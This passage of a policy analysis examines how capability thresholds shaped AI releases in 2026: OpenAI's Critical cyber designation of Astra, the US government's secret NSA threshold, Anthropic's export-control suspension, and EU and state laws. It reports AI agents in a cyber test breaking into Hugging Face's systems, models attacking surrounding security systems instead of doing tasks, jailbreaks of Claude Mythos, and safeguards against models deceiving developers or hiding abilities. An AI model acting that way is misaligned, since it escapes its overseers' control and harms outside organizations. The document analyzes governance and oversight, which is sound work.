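These conditions make the clause narrower than a right to match whatever competitors do, and outsiders would learn if OpenAI used it. But OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk has increased. It did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's designation and release, so the clause's effect in practice is still unknown.

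### From High to Critical

OpenAI first applied the High level to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It did so as a precaution, without definite evidence that the product could help a novice make a biological weapon.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Earlier models had improved at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve hidden data. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A watchdog alleged that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex broke OpenAI's safety commitments, which the company disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

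In both areas, the High level led OpenAI to add safeguards, but the company still released the model. Anthropic did much the same under ASL-3.

The Critical level could have restricted OpenAI much more, because it applies to development too. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A White House official said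 OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

The pause was partial, since training and tests that met the new requirements continued. At that point OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical. On 28 August, the company restarted a large training run that it had held back. Four days later it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The rule to halt all development therefore never took effect, because OpenAI never officially rated Astra as Critical and its safeguards as insufficient at the same time.

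OpenAI had expected to update its framework in time, but seems not to have done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, and that most of it dated from 2023. The designation on 1 September used the 2025 definition. The closest thing to a Critical standard in that announcement is a requirement that safeguards "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model and quickly contain the model's own unauthorized actions. Deciding whether safeguards meet that requirement again takes judgement.

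The evidence for the designation was strong, though not conclusive under the framework's wording. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it but offering no ideas. Astra produced a working browser attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

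Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that result, and the word "many", to keep Astra at High. It chose the stricter interpretation, which suggests that developers do not always interpret vague wording in their own favor. But by then the safeguards were in place, and the designation no longer threatened to stop the release.

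OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September. The general version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits (Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

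### What the Hugging Face breach had already changed

OpenAI had another reason for caution that summer besides the threshold. In July, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools, then decided case by case which work could resume. The pause was almost certainly a response to the breach, since OpenAI did not announce its finding about Astra until August.

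The cause of the two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to establish. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI paused it for its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, says more simply that OpenAI paused the training for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems.

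The timing also points to the breach as the cause. In the first week of August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, Michael Dalton of its technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The conclusion about Astra therefore cannot have caused the slowdown. Staff may already have seen worrying test results, because OpenAI was evaluating Astra that week, but the breach is the simpler explanation.

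OpenAI denied that it was simply reacting to the breach and said it was tightening its standards more broadly as models grew more capable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. A company has an interest in presenting an emergency measure as part of a plan, so OpenAI's explanation deserves less weight than the dates.

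OpenAI did take some steps because of the threshold. Its new monitoring system already covered training and tests in which its stronger models used tools. After the finding about Astra, the company extended it to every use of Astra with tools. This added a substantial computing load, equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. OpenAI also gave the finding as its reason for applying its strictest security requirements to work on Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of tasks were still paused until they could meet those requirements. The system card describes the same sequence, with strict controls after the breach and further safeguards once Astra looked as if it might be Critical. The later safeguards included encrypting saved versions of the model and testing its alignment before employees could use it.

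OpenAI's decision to hold back a large training run until 28 August involved both causes. The run was to produce future versions of Astra, so the evidence about Astra's abilities was directly relevant. OpenAI was also waiting for stronger security in the training environment, which the breach had shown to be weak.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The threshold explains much less about what happened after Astra's release. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Later that month, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In the post that proposes perplexity as a basis for shared limits, OpenAI has since said the pause was for "safety and security work", without mentioning a new threshold finding. Astra's Critical status did not change when the pause began, so it cannot by itself explain the timing. A new security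 incident could, and InfoCom, relaying TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of such incidents.

At the end of the month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, after it failed the company's internal safety standards. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), a commentary on the conservative opinion site RedState, treats the decision as a real commercial sacrifice. It quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it gives to users. Jain's description of the standards includes alignment, or whether a system behaves as its developers intend, whereas High and Critical are about what it can do.

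Alignment is one of the safeguards that OpenAI can rely on when it argues that a Critical model is safe enough. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and fell short on alignment, it may therefore have failed the framework's requirement for sufficient safeguards. In that case, the threshold helped to stop a release, which would be its largest known effect. OpenAI has not published such a finding. In November, it wrote that it held back models like this one when it needed more time to meet its "safety standards". It also described requirements introduced since the breach, such as stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). The decision may therefore have depended more on these newer standards than on the levels written in 2025.

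### Did the designation change how OpenAI released Astra?

The main evidence that the Critical finding changed what OpenAI did is the restrictions on customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) links stronger protections against harmful cyber actions to that finding. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The breach alone gave OpenAI less reason to restrict customers, because it happened in a research environment and OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

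OpenAI also added a release safeguard because of the breach rather than the Critical finding. It monitored Astra for unauthorized actions when customers used it, with a system modelled on its internal one. The breach shaped the testing too. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that its agents had been running when they broke into Hugging Face, and checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

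The other reading is that OpenAI would have restricted Astra even without a "Critical" level. Any developer that saw its model break into a current browser might have restricted access, regardless of its policy. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release over similar abilities, without clearly relying on a published threshold. OpenAI also started GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated only High, with a limited preview. The company had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and the restrictions on Astra continued that trend.

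This reading does not easily explain the announcement of 7 August. OpenAI applied burdensome requirements the day after concluding that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and more than three weeks before it was confident that Astra had. Without a level defined in advance, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to agree on what the test results required. The framework also gave staff and outsiders a public text to hold the company to. Some of the pressure on OpenAI may have been legal, since the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, applies parts of the same approach to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

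The threshold probably led OpenAI to protect Astra earlier and more thoroughly than it otherwise would have, and it may have delayed the release by a few weeks. The release began only 27 days after the 7 August announcement, and OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so it is unclear how much of that time was delay. The incidents explain the broader interruptions to training better than the threshold does.

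OpenAI's internal records could test this conclusion, especially the release date and access rules planned for Astra before 6 August. If the company already intended to reserve the strongest cyber features for selected testers, the designation did not cause that restriction. If it had planned an ordinary release and changed the plan after the Safety Advisory Group's review, the threshold is much more likely to have caused the restriction. The group's recommendation, and any changes leadership made to it, would show whether people inside the company were arguing about the word "Critical" or about the attacks themselves.

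The most useful record of the pauses would be a dated list of the work that OpenAI stopped, with the reason for each stop. OpenAI may well have such a list, because it reviewed its research tasks individually after the breach. The start date of the two-week training pause is especially important, because if the pause began in July, the announcement about Astra cannot have caused it. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would need to release the capability rating and the assessment of safeguards. Those documents would show whether the model failed a requirement that applied because it was Critical, or a safety standard that OpenAI would have applied at any level.

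## Washington's unpublished cyber threshold

OpenAI published its definition of "Critical" more than a year before applying it to Astra, so outsiders could compare the company's reasoning with the definition. The US government also has a cyber threshold for frontier models, but it keeps the text secret. President Trump directed officials to set the threshold when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026.

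According to The Next Web, an earlier, stricter draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review period before release, and Trump called off the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

### The text of the order

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, makes this determination after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.

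The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If so, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days. The developer can also help officials choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to these partners, not from the public release as news reports often say, so the public may have to wait longer.

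A developer that ignores the framework faces no penalty under the order. Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that statement covers only Section 3, and a later clause preserves the powers that other laws already give government departments. An analysis in Just Security, a legal publication, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

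The order never defines a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways a dangerous model could escape review: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the report says it is unclear what resources the testing would have.

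### What developers can learn about the line

The threshold is secret but not necessarily vague, since the NSA may well have an exact score in mind. But a developer that cannot see the score has to guess, much as it would if there were no number. It can compare its model with others on public cyber tests or ask the government. The newsletter hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that asking is the only way to find out whether a model is covered. Even then, officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is above the threshold without learning by how much.

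Unlike the developer in the earlier worked example, a developer here can submit its model to narrow the range in which the line might lie. The secrecy therefore gives it a reason to cooperate.

Developers that cooperate would also have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the review, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at White House meetings. A company that relies on its newest model for research might mind this more than a month of lost sales. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release, which would shorten the disruption to research but leave less time to fix a problem.

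According to the same report, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. "State of the art" is a relative standard. If officials apply it literally, a model that matches last year's covered model could escape review because better ones now exist. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their cyber abilities can be just as dangerous, and a developer cannot recall them once people have copies.

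### What has come out since August

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final. It had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin to use the framework, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The order called for a framework designed "with AI developers", but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

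The order did not require this degree of secrecy. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework.

By September, the public still did not know what standards the government was asking companies to meet. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* also reports that neither the companies nor the administration have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Outsiders know that OpenAI submitted Astra because Altman mentioned it, calling the process "productive". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

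Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first responded with 132 pages, with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in those pages beyond the names of two officials who had joined the discussions.

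On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, but it had to supply an index describing each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index's contents. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government pointed to a 24 May draft of an executive order for the legal authority. The other 28 records, which are emails to AI laboratories and one letter from the Commerce Department, identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal.

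The messages about trusted partners in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the framework was final. The government withheld the messages on the grounds that the partner lists came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Some developers therefore gave the government their customers' names and received approvals in return, which is a substantial change in how a company releases a product.

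In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the small Commerce Department center that tests new models has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the center more money and influence, while critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings. The order assigns the threshold to the NSA, so the government may still be able to measure cyber capability despite the center's weakness. But outsiders have lost a source of published test results that they could have compared with the government's decisions.

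### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without using the framework. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguarded public version, Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, published in The Straits Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

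Formally, this was a licensing requirement that applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, though accounts often call it a ban or a suspension. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

The legal basis was export control law, under which the government restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identifies two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries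 such as China or Russia. According to the analysis, applying these rules to a model is novel, as is treating giving someone access to it as an export.

The Commerce Department therefore based the letter on a power it already had, not on Executive Order 14409. The letter did not contradict the order's wording, because the promise not to require licenses applied only to Section 3. That distinction probably did little to reassure a developer that had taken the promise as a general assurance.

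The government seems to have acted because another company claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around its safeguards. An administration official described that claim, according to the Axios report relayed in CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. Anthropic also understood the concern to be a method of bypassing safeguards, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details. Anthropic considered the response disproportionate and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

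The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the bypass. Anthropic restored access the next day.

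By Anthropic's own dates, the controls lasted 18 days, and most customers could not use the models again until the 19th day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds this down to two weeks. The law firm's analysis places the second letter one week after the first, but the dates it gives for the two letters are 14 days apart.

| Period in 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
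|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 25 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | Selected US organizations only | Off for all customers | Small group of partners |
| 1 to 8 July | Access restored | Access restored worldwide | Small group of partners |
| From 9 July | Access restored | Access restored worldwide | Public release |

No published capability threshold applied to Anthropic during these weeks. The NSA's threshold was not due until August, and the Commerce Department never identified a capability level that the models had passed.

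### The request about GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, to a small group of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it was responding to a government request. It had shown officials what the models could do, and called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with them on the order's framework and a repeatable process for later models. Forlini (2026) reported that the public release followed on 9 July, after the government had worked closely with OpenAI.

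Accounts differ on who chose the partners. Stratfor describes them as vetted by the federal government, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that officials asked for vetted partners only. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The index of withheld records supports the claim of government vetting, because the first message it lists about cleared partners dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement. However, the index does not name the companies, so that message may have been about Mythos 5.

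For 13 days, OpenAI held back models that were ready to sell from most customers. This was a real concession, but OpenAI made it at the government's request, so it is weaker evidence of the company's own caution than it seemed alongside its other cyber safeguards.

### Order, suspension or procurement

Developers might have cooperated because the order asked them to, because they feared a letter like Anthropic's, or because they hoped to sell to the government. The order alone explains little about the access they gave officials, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements that let the government's standards institute test major models before and after release, and the framework was supposed to mirror evaluations already taking place. On 21 July, Google announced that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it could have done for any of the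 three reasons.

The limits on customers were the larger change. OpenAI referred to the order when it accepted them, but the framework was unfinished and the order did not require OpenAI to accept them. The suspension better explains the timing, because two weeks earlier OpenAI had seen its main rival lose its newest products within hours, with no reasons given and no end date. Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested on 16 June that the Fable 5 action might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

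Suppose a developer thinks that skipping a review carries a one-in-five chance of an 18-day suspension. The expected loss is 3.6 days, compared with as many as 30 days for the review, so the developer would prefer a full 30-day review only if a day of suspension cost more than eight times as much as a day of delay. It might, because a suspension takes a working product away from existing customers, and Anthropic said its model had reached hundreds of millions of people. Lutnick's letter also applied "until further notice", so nobody knew in advance that the controls would last only 18 days. That uncertainty was especially damaging for Anthropic because it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier.

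There is less evidence for the procurement explanation. On 5 June, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A developer that wanted this business had a reason to stay on good terms with the government. The Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, during the dispute over military use of its models, so companies knew that the government might punish a supplier that resisted. But Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contract before it cooperated in June, and its urgent aim was to get its products back online. No account of the GPT-5.6 preview connects OpenAI's decision to a particular contract.

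The framework may create a commercial incentive to participate. The government helps choose which customers get a model early, so participation can become an advantage over competitors, as hightechir argues. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". That seems a fair description of OpenAI's position on 26 June, but it fits smaller developers less well because many of them appear to fall outside the framework.

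### The September Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary promises. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts it with the June order. Public concern about AI had grown since June, but the administration chose lighter oversight, which Trump called self-policing.

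Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Internal controls monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, and should prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and outside auditors then make their own assessment. An independent committee of each company's board reads both reports and enforces any corrections.

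According to the two law firms, the Accord sets no capability level at which a company must stop or delay a model. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its outside auditors could still add some monitoring. The June framework lets officials see a model shortly before release, while an auditor could also check a company's controls during training. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so government officials might not learn of a failure.

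Existing law may matter more to developers than this promise. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. If a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the commission might treat the promise as deceptive, which would indirectly enforce the Accord. The commission's chairman is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy. That group is considering how liability laws could apply to AI companies, and its report is due in early February 2027.

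### Secrecy and the risk of abuse

Officials have a plausible reason to hide the tests themselves. Publishing them could show attackers which abilities matter most and let developers train a model to score below the threshold without making it safer. Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The column also argues that there probably isn't much of a safety standard to reveal yet, because nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe.

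Flexibility also has some value, because a jailbreak can make a model dangerous overnight in a way that a threshold written months earlier may not cover. In June, the Commerce Department acted quickly on a risk that no published threshold covered. But its power to do so came from a public statute, so the case does not show that the government needs a secret framework to act fast.

Critics worry more about what officials can do when nobody knows the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that outsiders can't tell whether a model won approval on its merits or through political favor. Restrictions raise the same doubt. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without giving reasons while the company was in a months-long dispute with the administration. The reported jailbreak and the end of the controls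 after Anthropic added safeguards point to a security concern. But retaliation could still have affected how severe the response was, and the government has published nothing that would show whether it did.

Secrecy also favors the companies that attended the August meeting, because they know what the framework contains, while smaller laboratories have to decide whether to join without reading it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would make NSA reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

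An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the government keep its attack tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to see whether to expect a review. The screen would probably flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but a small laboratory could plan for the review, and a court or congressional committee could check whether officials had treated two similar models alike. Publishing the screen would give attackers little help, because a model's size or public test score does not reveal which vulnerabilities the NSA is looking for.

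## Laws that enforce a threshold someone else defines

A developer cannot read the NSA's threshold, but it can read the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) before it trains a model. Each law contains a number that helps determine which developers it covers. Neither law specifies precisely how dangerous a model may be. Both leave much of that to the developer, and officials can then penalize a developer that breaks the limits it wrote.

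### The European compute line

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a decimal point. Engineers often estimate the total by multiplying the model's number of weights by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. By that formula, a model with 100 billion weights exceeds the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

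A developer that crosses the compute threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but doesn't have to stop, and it may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. The threshold is a proxy for a much looser definition. The Act defines systemic risk through "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and through significant effects on the EU market, such as foreseeable harm to public health or safety. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list sets no limits on how likely or how large these harms may be.

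There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has kept a training run below 10²⁵ operations to avoid these duties. A frontier developer would give up a lot by doing so. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that threshold, so the developer would be competing with less training compute than a leading model used three years earlier. A smaller developer might give up less by staying just below the threshold. If many did, their training runs would cluster there, as reported incomes sometimes do below a tax threshold. But few developers publish exact compute figures, so outsiders can't easily check.

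### Acceptable risk, as the developer defines it

A developer above the threshold has to assess and reduce systemic risk, but the Act does not say how much risk may remain. One way to demonstrate compliance is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

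Under the Code's safety chapter, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For every systemic risk it identifies, it defines tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains why the risk at each tier would be acceptable. If the risk fails these criteria, the company has to fix the problem before going ahead. The tiers must be measurable, which many published frameworks don't offer, but the developer still chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold, such as which virology test to use and what score counts as a pass.

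Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. It is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' results. The AI Office has limited staff for this. By the Commission's count, it had somewhat more than 125 people in 2025 for all its work, of which frontier models are only a part.

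The office sent its first requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information".

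The title leaves it unclear whether companies had to answer the requests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but explains that under the Act's rules for some AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, each request must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that didn't answer would be taking a considerable risk, so the requests were probably binding in practice.

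According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office asked both companies about incidents that summer in which their models broke into outside organizations. It did so after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The office's ability to make developers disclose more than they had chosen to is the clearest effect of the AI Act on frontier developers so far. The Act has not visibly changed what they train or release. Both companies attributed their pauses and delays in 2026 to security problems and test results, not to European law.

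### Models that never reach the market

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside it. On this view, a company could run its most dangerous model internally for months and have no duties to the AI Office until it put the model on the market. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, so its voluntary framework would reach further than the law.

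Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The text partly supports her, since it requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. But that duty applies to the provider of a model on the market, and it is unclear whether it covers a different model that the same company has never released.

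The breach falls between these positions. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* notes that it involved GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had just released to the public, and a more capable unreleased model. The company may have been testing a version of GPT-5.6 without its public safeguards, and a lawyer could argue that this was a separate research model. OpenAI seems to have chosen not to make that argument. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that the company notified the EU of the hack under the Act.

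### How California turns a policy into a duty

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The state doesn't approve the framework, but once a company has published a threshold and said what it will do when a model reaches it, failing to do so breaks the law.

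The company also may not misstate how well it complies. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A developer may still change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

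The state depends heavily on the companies for monitoring. Large developers regularly send it assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and they must report critical safety incidents. Employees who report dangers have legal protection. The public will see little of this, because the yearly reports required of the state from January 2027 will be anonymized and aggregated, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

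New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also makes developers publish a framework and follow it. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and courts would have had to decide what that meant, as they do with "reasonable care". The final law dropped the ban and moved closer to California's, so New York will enforce the thresholds developers set in their frameworks rather than a vague one of its own.

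Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor could find a breach that a company had missed or kept quiet about. Neither of the other two states can count on that. But an audit's value depends on the standard the auditor uses. OpenAI has proposed a federal law that builds on the three state laws and includes a yearly audit. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this audit would test whether a laboratory follows its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. If Illinois's auditors work the same way, a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

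### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said the model had reached the threshold and OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

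OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The group had treated high cyber risk, which GPT-5.3-Codex had reached, as enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI had said in the safety report published with the model that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability.

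OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

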